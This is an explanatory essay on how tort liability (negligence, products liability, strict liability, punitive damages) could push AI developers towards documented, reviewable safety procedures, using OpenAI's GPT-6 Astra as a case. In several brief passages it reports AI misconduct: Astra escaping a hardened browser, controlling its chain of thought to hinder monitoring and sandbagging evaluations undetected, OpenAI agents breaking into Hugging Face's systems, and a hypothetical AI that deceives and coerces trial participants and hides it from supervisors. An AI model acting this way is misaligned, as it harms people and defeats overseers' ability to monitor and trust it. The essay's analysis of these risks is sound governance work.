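# Liability exposure as an incentive for documented and reviewable AI safety procedures

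## What is a reviewable safety procedure, and what can an AI developer be sued for?

Liability exposure is the risk of having to pay, after a lawsuit, for harm that one's conduct or products have caused. Carmakers and hospitals have long faced it, and several writers on AI governance think it could also change how companies build and release AI models. They expect a company that anticipates lawsuits from injured people to test its models more carefully, record what it found and why it went ahead, and keep that record in a form outsiders can check. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that the prospect of court judgments and costly settlements can push companies towards safer practices, though they would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic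 Liability*, arguing that thorough documentation both lowers a developer's exposure and makes its models safer.

This section is about the deployment decisions of frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A deployment decision is the choice whether to release a model to users or to run it inside the company with access to real systems. Outsiders rarely take part in that choice and can judge it only by what the company wrote down and what happens next.

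### The records one model leaves

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published dated documents at several points leading up to the release, so Astra is a useful example.

The first record is the safety framework, which predates the model and is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite of the April 2025 text was under way.

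OpenAI's staff run automated evaluations against performance thresholds set in advance, add slower expert studies where the first results leave doubt, and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with the measures against it, and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI has published some of Astra's results. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at that level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.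 In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's involvement, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, so these records are equivalent to a release committee's minutes. A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. This small addition is valuable because someone who reads the file a year later can check whether those conditions have come about.

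A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains test results by category and a dated change log. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. The card also includes unwelcome findings, such as that Astra controls its own chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) better than its predecessor did, which makes Astra harder to monitor.

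A safety case, which is more ambitious, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Twenty-five days after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described full safety cases as an aspiration. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced them by November, along with a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage from research to release.

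The last item is the incident log, a record of what went wrong. The closest thing to one in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is a response plan, under which staff rate an event's severity, look for its root cause and work out whether they must report it to the authorities. OpenAI commits to a written retrospective only "if needed".

### Documented and reviewable

A documented procedure is a fixed sequence of safety steps that leaves a written record of what the developer tested, found and decided. The procedure is also reviewable if someone who took no part in the decision can use that record to check whether the decision was sound, which many documented procedures don't allow.

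In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's training. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Under its own framework, OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Anyone checking the release decision would want to know that threshold, when OpenAI set it, and why the company was willing to rely on its other defences for the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse. *Path to Astra* does not include this information. It gives the results and then states OpenAI's belief that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The internal Safeguards Report may well contain what is missing, in which case the procedure is reviewable for people who can read that report and only documented for everyone else.

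A complete file can also be worthless if its safety case merely justifies a conclusion somebody had already reached, which engineers call "paper safety." Feakins and colleagues worry that research on safety cases for AI is moving in this direction, because much of it concentrates on the finished model and argues that tests found nothing alarming. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and testing is one of many steps. A reviewer who receives only the release-stage file cannot examine how the developer trained the model, which may be where a problem began.

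The reviewer of a safety procedure may be a later employee, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so an engineer working on the next model has good reason to check whether the old argument still holds. Staff can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. An outside auditor may see much more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four independent evaluators access to model checkpoints, source code and technical documentation, and to the researchers who did the work. A regulator sees what the law entitles it to see, and OpenAI (2026) tied its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May, to new Californian and European rules. A court usually reviews the procedure last,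 perhaps years after the decision, but unlike employees and invited auditors, it can order the company to hand over documents that the company would rather withhold.

### How a civil suit works

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Each US state has its own tort law, though the fifty versions are closely related. The most familiar tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually split a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and damage. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the person suing (the plaintiff) has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

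Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate each of these with a hypothetical case. Researchers test a powerful model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose some of those machines belong to a hospital, and the hospital sues.

Duty is seldom the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove, because courts generally hold that everyone must avoid creating unreasonable risks for others. Some courts, however, might find no duty towards distant victims whom the developer could not have foreseen.

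The parties would argue mostly about breach. The hospital must show that the company fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable in the circumstances. Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat should have had a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. However, Choi does not think courts would expect developers to use new research that few practitioners have adopted. He suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better while methods change this fast. Under that rule, a professional meets the standard by following an established school of practice, even if other schools disagree.

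Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable. The company could reply that better containment would also have failed, and its test records would then become evidence for one side or the other. If a criminal had used a released model to write the worm, the company would argue that the criminal broke the causal chain, and courts in different states may well disagree about that. Choi gives much less weight to the argument that the model itself was the independent actor.

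Damage means an injury that courts recognise. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, but purely financial loss often does not. Reckless conduct that causes no such injury does not support a negligence claim.

The hospital starts the suit by filing a complaint, in which it states what it believes happened and why the law entitles it to money. At this point it has probably seen none of the company's internal files. The company typically responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the hospital would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge agrees, the case ends and the hospital doesn't see the files. If not, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The hospital's lawyers can then read the committee papers, test reports and staff messages. The public may still see little of this material,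 because judges often let the parties keep it confidential. If the two sides still disagree about facts that matter, the case goes to trial, where a jury usually gives the verdict.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. In a settlement, the defendant usually pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. They can settle at any stage, including just before the defendant must hand over documents.

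### Three forms of liability, and a different kind of plaintiff

The worm case is a negligence case, so the court examines the company's conduct. A record of what the company tested and why it thought its containment was adequate is therefore directly relevant to the outcome.

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a highway barrier and injures a passenger. The passenger argues that the design of the car, including its software, was defective, and in many states must identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The claim is about the car rather than the engineers' conduct, but this makes less difference in practice than it might seem because, as Choi observes, most of products liability now also depends on what is reasonable. It is less clear whether a general-purpose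 model counts as a "product" at all. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software, and the most common answer was that it is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. In an AI case, a model that can carry out cyberattacks unaided might get out of its developer's servers despite excellent security and wreck a water utility's control system. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably add frontier AI to the list, but they stress that courts are reluctant to lengthen it. Choi worries that strict liability would only penalize developers if nobody knows how to prevent the harm, because the rule works best when a company knows how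 to prevent it at a sensible cost and needs only a reason to do so.

The value of a safety record to the company that keeps it depends on which of these rules applies. Proof of careful testing can defeat a negligence claim but is no defence to strict liability. Even under strict liability, the testing may save the company more than it costs by preventing an accident.

Unlike the hospital or the passenger, a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the public, often under consumer-protection statutes. In many such cases, the attorney general must prove that the company violated the statute, but not that a particular person suffered an injury. Attorneys general can often demand documents before suing, so they may start with evidence that a private plaintiff gets only in discovery. They also tend to seek different remedies, namely civil penalties and court orders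 that change how the company behaves. A court order can prescribe a safety procedure, whereas a damages award makes carelessness expensive but leaves the company to decide how to respond. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, as ITPro reported.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that liability produces reviewable safety procedures is really four claims in a row:

1. Exposure to suit raises the expected cost of a careless deployment decision.
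2. That expected cost leads the developer to adopt safety procedures.
3. The procedures leave records that others can check.
4. Procedures of this kind make deployment decisions safer.

Each link can fail while the other three hold.

Expected cost, in the first link, is roughly the chance of harm, times the chance that the harm leads to a payment, times the size of the payment, plus legal fees. In a hypothetical example, if a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damage, the expected harm is $1 million. If only one such harm in ten leads to full payment, the developer's expected bill is $100,000 before fees. The chance of payment could be very low for AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login, where the victim never learns that AI was involved. The size of the payment is also limited, because a company cannot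 pay more than it has.

The second link fails if the developer finds a cheaper response than better procedures. It might buy insurance or, as Choi warns, move work to outside contractors to shed responsibility. The Astra documents, though extensive, are weak evidence for this link. OpenAI explains its recent measures by citing new legal requirements, a White House accord with AI companies, and the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any of these could have led to much of the same paperwork without the threat of a tort suit. But companies rarely say publicly that they fear being sued, so OpenAI's silence about that threat is little evidence that it had no effect.

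A developer can break the third link by making important decisions in conversation without recording them, or by keeping careful records but showing outsiders only a summary. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

The fourth link matters most to anyone a model might harm. Kierans and colleagues draw on two studies of nuclear power. In one, judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance documents can reduce an operator's liability. This suggests that records benefit operators, but it doesn't show whether the reactors were any safer. The other study, in contrast, describes Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures because officials and operators had learned to overlook uncomfortable knowledge.

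An honest record of a safety test can still mislead a reviewer. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A reviewer could check all of the test report on such a model, find nothing wrong with the procedure, and still approve an unsafe release.

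## Why would the threat of a lawsuit lead a developer to write its safety decisions down?

A company sued for negligence can admit that its model hurt someone and still win if the jury finds that the company was careful. By the time of the trial, the engineers who tested the model may have left, and the executives who released it may not remember why they thought it was ready. A test report or set of minutes from the week of the decision is much better evidence than anyone's memory three years later, which is the basic reason to expect negligence law to encourage developers to keep records. Legal scholars disagree about how strong this incentive is and whether a different rule would make models safer.

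### What the jury decides

Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, No. 401, jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. A developer can respond with evidence of which tests it ran, the results, and what it changed because of them. The developers sued so far have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case when it pointed to its testing before release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

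How much care is enough? The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge who in 1947 had to decide a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

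Suppose a developer could pay $3 million for an outside test that would catch a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the test is negligent. If the test would catch the flaw only half the time, it would prevent only $2.5 million of expected loss, and the developer may reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

No. 401 gives jurors no formula to apply, but the lawyers will argue about the same three quantities, and the developer's files are usually the best evidence of what it believed about them at the time. If the developer considered the outside test, found that it would miss most such flaws and paid for better monitoring instead, it can show the jury its records of that decision. A developer that never considered the question has to come up with an answer after the accident, when the risk looks obvious to everyone.

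A developer still has to justify its safety decisions when it does what its competitors do. Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite, shows that an entire industry's custom can be negligent. The rule matters for frontier AI because custom there consists of the habits of a handful of companies under similar commercial pressure. If all of them cut testing to a week, each would still need its own reasons for thinking a week was enough.

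Industry custom can also count against a developer that falls behind it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already have some legal force because a court can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice. A plaintiff could plausibly use a competitor's safety framework in the same way and ask why the defendant skipped a test that the competitor runs routinely. The developer would then want a written explanation for skipping the test that predates the lawsuit.

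### Conduct and product

Jurors in a products liability case over a design defect may receive a different instruction, No. 1204. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design would have cost. These are roughly Hand's quantities, applied to a finished product.

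Ramakrishnan thinks a focus on the product's design is misplaced in many AI cases. Engineers design a brake directly, but a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are found by an automated training process. Suppose a developer gives its model faultless instructions but tests it too little, and so releases it with a hidden tendency to behave dangerously. Asking jurors about an "alternative design" is then a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. Or suppose employees who are meant to review suspicious activity fail to notice a customer using the model to plan a cyberattack. There may be nothing wrong with the model, and the carelessness is in how the company supervised its use.

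Products liability also covers only products that somebody sells or distributes, so it wouldn't normally apply when a developer runs a model inside the company or when a thief takes the weights from a badly guarded server. That leaves a large gap, which negligence covers. Ramakrishnan cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of harm from an internal deployment.

The two instructions do differ, but it is easy to exaggerate how much the difference matters for record-keeping. No. 1204 puts the burden of justifying the design on the defendant, so a developer that kept a record of the alternatives it rejected is better placed than one that didn't. Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan describes as probably the leading defender of products liability for AI, argues that plaintiffs could also use evidence about data cleaning and testing in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but thinks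 that jurors told to consider the design will misjudge the importance of such evidence. A developer worried mainly about No. 1204 would have most reason to document its design choices, while one worried about No. 401 would also want records of its testing, monitoring and discussions before release.

Under some versions of products liability, even good records would be useless as a defence. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, examines a test that treats a departure from the manufacturer's manifest intentions as a malfunction. AI developers tend to express safety goals as outcomes to prevent, such as "filter harmful content", so under this test every failure of a safety measure counts as a malfunction, however careful the design was. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". A developer facing it might well hesitate to state a safety goal precisely,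 because plaintiffs could hold the developer to that goal and the developer would gain nothing by stating it.

Ramakrishnan proposes a milder malfunction rule within negligence. At present the plaintiff has to produce evidence of carelessness, and a developer without records doesn't automatically lose. Under his proposal, the fact that a chatbot actively encouraged a child to commit suicide would alone be enough to take the question of carelessness to the jury. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Records would then matter much more than they do now, because a developer without them would probably lose.

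### The general counsel's argument

Employees within a developer want different things, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives more influence to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the company's leaders that matching or exceeding best practices for testing and safeguards will give the company some protection against a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, because good practice is no defence. Lawyers and compliance staff would then have less influence, and businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks, would make more of the decisions.

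This is a plausible account of how a legal threat could lead a company to adopt a procedure. Lawyers and compliance officers are also the people most likely to want that procedure in writing. But Ramakrishnan offers no evidence that companies behave this way, and he overstates the contrast with strict liability. Under strict liability, a general counsel can still point out that preventing an accident is cheaper than paying for one, at least if the company could afford to pay. Lawyers also might not recommend more testing, since test results can become evidence for the other side.

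### When the company cannot pay

The general counsel's argument is most useful when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Such a company is judgment-proof, and liability deters it less than it should because it loses the same amount whether the damage is slightly or vastly more than it can pay.

Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways to release a model. The safer release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it and both are equally likely. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing.

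In a footnote, he gives a more detailed example that we can use to check how far this reasoning goes. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm. It can buy a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the price of each regime is its total cost, and that every harm leads to a successful suit unless the developer met the legal standard, in which case it pays nothing.

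The table shows what each regime costs the developer under strict liability. Its expected payment is the remaining risk multiplied by $5 billion, which is all it has to pay with.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
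| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer picks the basic regime at $60 million. This is a bad choice for everyone else, because moving from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm.

Now suppose that negligence applies and the court treats the advanced regime as the standard of care. The developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, or choose the basic regime and face a total of $60 million, so it picks the advanced regime. Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive here than strict liability because meeting the standard eliminates its liability. Under strict liability, the extra $40 million of spending would save it only $25 million in expected payments.

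On these numbers, the advanced regime is worth paying for only if the developer can later show that it adopted it. If the developer adopts the advanced regime but keeps no usable record of it, and the jury therefore finds against it, its total is $75 million rather than $50 million. A developer that expected this would go back to the basic regime.

But a court that followed the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then choose to be negligent, since complying would cost $200 million and the basic regime would cost it a total of $60 million.

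Ramakrishnan's figures support a significant incentive under negligence to adopt the advanced regime, but not the comprehensive one, though he claims both. Even if a jury gave partial credit for effort, the basic regime would cost this developer at most $60 million in expectation, while the comprehensive one would cost at least $200 million. The incentive to adopt the advanced regime also depends on a fairly dependable jury. If the developer would certainly lose after choosing the basic regime, it will pay for the advanced one only if it expects that choice to win more than 60% of the time.

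A richer developer has more to lose. Under negligence, it would comply with a comprehensive standard if it had about $30 billion in assets, whereas under strict liability it would need $37.5 billion before it chose the comprehensive regime on its own. So negligence keeps a modest advantage at the top of the range.

The $5 billion figure is too low for the largest developers of frontier models, though it might fit a small start-up or a thinly funded subsidiary whose parent isn't liable for its debts. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that put American technology giants' spending on AI at more than $700 billion for the year. Even if ten companies shared that sum equally, each would be spending more than $70 billion. Spending isn't the same as money available to pay a judgment, however, and a young company's value may largely disappear after a disaster.

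For a developer with $100 billion, both rules lead to the comprehensive regime, so the choice between them doesn't affect its precautions in this example. The judgment-proof problem returns when the harm is larger, as in Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar case, but his argument is also stronger there. If a developer has $500 billion at stake and a 1% risk of disaster, raising its chance of persuading the jury by ten percentage points is worth $500 million (10% of 1% of $500 billion), which would pay for a great deal of testing and documentation.

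### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro, wants strict liability for advanced AI and has probably done more than anyone else to develop the case for it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he starts by observing that developers create risks for people who neither buy nor use their models. Economists call such costs externalities. If the developer has to pay for them, it has a reason to weigh them properly, and the government doesn't have to work out in advance which precautions are best.

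In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have taken a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether they should have built the model at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

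If Weil is right, developers under a negligence rule would document that they had followed established techniques, but would have less reason to record a serious debate about whether to release. Under strict liability, they would pay even for harm that no established technique could have prevented, so they would have a reason to look for new techniques or to wait. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he imagined a developer that thinks a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. He would want it to wait six months for better tools for understanding what happens inside the model.

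Courts could adopt strict liability by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil's examples of such activities in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Legislatures could also adopt strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

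Ramakrishnan's main worry is that liability may lead developers to hold back capabilities that would do more good than harm. A model may help many people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm would collect only part of the benefit. Judges in negligence cases can take those benefits into account. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, with grants or prizes, and make developers pay for the risks. This would work if governments could identify the right things to subsidise, which seems harder for a general-purpose model than for, say, a vaccine.

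### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, as the example of the $5 billion developer shows. Weil proposes to address this by changing punitive damages, the money that courts award beyond compensation. If a catastrophe would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would leave no working courts, then courts have to charge the developer for the risk beforehand. He would have them do this when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

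In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

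Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let the award greatly exceed the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules and legislatures could do it faster.

The $2 billion award is also too small, because the developer pays it only if the near miss happens and somebody sues successfully. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that, its expected punitive bill when it decides to deploy is $200 million, a tenth of the risk it is creating. The jury would have to increase the award to make up the difference. Weil concedes a related point, that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

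Combining his proposal with Ramakrishnan's footnote gives some idea of how common near misses would have to be. Suppose the $5 billion developer is strictly liable and, after a near miss, also pays punitive damages equal to the expected catastrophic harm that its safety regime left in place. This example leaves out compensation for the near miss itself. If the chance of such a judgment is one in five under every regime, the developer's total expected costs are $460 million for the basic regime, $275 million for the advanced and $245 million for the comprehensive. It chooses the comprehensive regime, a result that neither strict liability nor negligence could achieve alone. If the chance is one in twenty, the totals are $160 million, $125 million and $215 million, and the developer chooses the advanced regime.

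A developer could also respond by preventing the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes concentrating punitive damages on the kinds of accident where precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That makes sense in principle, but it gives the jury another difficult quantity to estimate.

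The punitive part of the scheme also makes the developer's reasoning relevant again. On AXRP, Weil said the jury should ask what risk the people who trained and deployed the system ought to have perceived when they made those decisions. The developer's own risk assessment would be obvious evidence. A low estimate backed by good tests could save the company billions, but a high one could cost it as much, which might discourage anyone from writing it down.

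### Can a release be negligent in itself?

Ramakrishnan disputes the view behind Weil's SUV argument that negligence covers only how carefully someone does something (what economists call the care level) and not how much of it they do (the activity level). He argues that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can count as a lack of care, and that in any case courts sometimes find it negligent to do a thing at all. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

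He accepts that judges sometimes throw out such claims, usually out of deference to social norms or to other branches of government. Nobody expects drivers to justify each trip, for example, but he doubts people feel the same way about releasing an AI system that might behave dangerously in unpredictable ways. Jurors working from an instruction as broad as No. 401 are unlikely to care about the economists' distinction. A developer that said it had released a dangerous model because it had no way to reduce the risk would risk punitive damages.

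The Pennsylvania rule is hard to meet, since few general-purpose models will be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also relies on the broader principle that a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, which could apply to releasing a model. Neither he nor Weil can cite a settled line of AI cases. If Ramakrishnan's prediction is right, a developer needs a record of why it released the model at all, not just a checklist of completed tests. That record would need to include what the developer knew about the remaining risk and why it didn't wait.

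*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues for applying negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use of AI and the type of harm, rather than one rule for everything.

### Would better testing have prevented the harm?

Weil's other objection to negligence is that causation may be very hard to prove, because nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model. A plaintiff who proves that the developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the problem and delayed the release. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would need to show only that the model caused the harm.

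Ramakrishnan responds that courts have dealt with this kind of problem before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that he would have read and obeyed a warning, so many courts presume that he would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

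Jurors also usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. Ramakrishnan argues that in practice a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness gets some leeway on causation. He speculates that strict liability could even backfire, because judges who no longer heard evidence of carelessness might demand better proof of causation and dismiss more cases.

Plaintiffs' leeway in proving causation is least certain when they can't show that the defendant's model was involved at all, because Calabresi's rule assumes a known negligent act and an accident of the kind that act made more likely. Where courts do grant the leeway, records showing that the developer tested thoroughly help it deny carelessness and make a jury less willing to assume that one more test would have prevented the injury.

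## When does the threat of a lawsuit discourage testing and record-keeping?

Careful records help a developer most when they show that tests went well. If a developer releases a model after a test goes badly and somebody gets hurt, the test report may become the plaintiff's best evidence. A developer that expects this may choose not to run the test, or to run it and write nothing down.

The report could help a plaintiff prove causation, because it shows how the model fails, which an outsider could otherwise learn only through expensive research. It would also show that the company knew about the danger, so the plaintiff would no longer have to argue that it ought to have known. A company that knew of a serious risk and ignored it may also owe punitive damages. If nobody ran the test, the plaintiff has to prove all of this some other way, and may well fail.

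### Ignorance as a defence

The classic account of this incentive, Wagner's (1997) *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, starts with the plaintiff's burden of proof. Someone who develops cancer twenty years after working with a solvent can't win without scientific research showing that the solvent can cause such an illness. Some of the missing research is not feasible. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to raise six million rodents. Other studies are missing only because nobody has paid for them.

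Courts make the plaintiff bear both kinds of uncertainty, although the manufacturer is much better able to pay for a missing study. Government laboratories can't do all the missing studies themselves. By the late 1980s, they had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that federal agencies had nominated, and each study took six to eight years. A manufacturer that does no research therefore has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". Doing excellent research doesn't reliably protect it, because only some courts excuse a company whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed.

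Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce. This fits her theory, but it doesn't show how much of the lack of research the courts caused. Tests cost money whether or not anyone sues, and Wagner blamed markets and regulators as well as courts. She also noted that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect testing for this kind of harm.

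Margaret Berger reached a similar view the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. In a passage that Ramakrishnan cites, she explains why a company acting sensibly in its own interest may choose not to test its products and publish the results. Both scholars proposed freeing plaintiffs from the usual burden of proving causation, so that a manufacturer could no longer avoid liability by never doing the research. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner still calls for liability rules that make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

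### From chemicals to AI models

Wagner's argument is about harms that take years to appear. She accepts that it may not hold for immediate injuries, or for a rare disease that doctors can trace to one substance. AI can cause both kinds of harm. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the transcript shows what the model wrote, so the developer gains little from not having tested for that behaviour. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, or heavy use slowly worsens the mental health of thousands of people, the victims may be in much the same position as the worker with the solvent.

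Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers may have a stronger incentive than most manufacturers to avoid learning about problems with their products. Market pressure already discourages any company from looking for such problems, and the prospect of lawsuits adds to that pressure. Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to run tests, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. This slightly overstates the difference, since he elsewhere cites California and New York statutes that require large developers to adopt safety protocols. He is more persuasive in arguing that if AI companies stop looking, nobody else can easily take over, because most of the people and information needed to understand the newest models are inside those companies.

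His best example is how a developer releases a model. The developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model, or keep them and let customers use the model through an interface that logs what they do. Publishing the weights carries a higher risk of misuse. But if a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model was used, whereas logs might have shown this. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier release.

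Some invented numbers show how large this advantage could be. Suppose a logged release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that causes $500 million in damage, and the victims could trace the attack to the model 80% of the time. An open release has a 2% chance of leading to the same attack, but the victims could trace it only 10% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer's expected liability is $4 million for the logged release and only $1 million for the open one, even though the open release is twice as likely to lead to an attack.

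Under negligence, the developer must also consider how its choice will look to a jury, and Ramakrishnan expects jurors to hold an open release against the developer if it had no good reason for it. In the example, this makes the logged release cheaper only if jurors are more than four times as likely to find the open release careless as the logged one. If they would blame the developer in 20% of logged cases and 90% of open ones, the expected bills are $800,000 and $900,000, so the logged release is slightly cheaper. If they would instead blame it in half of the logged cases, the open release is cheaper.

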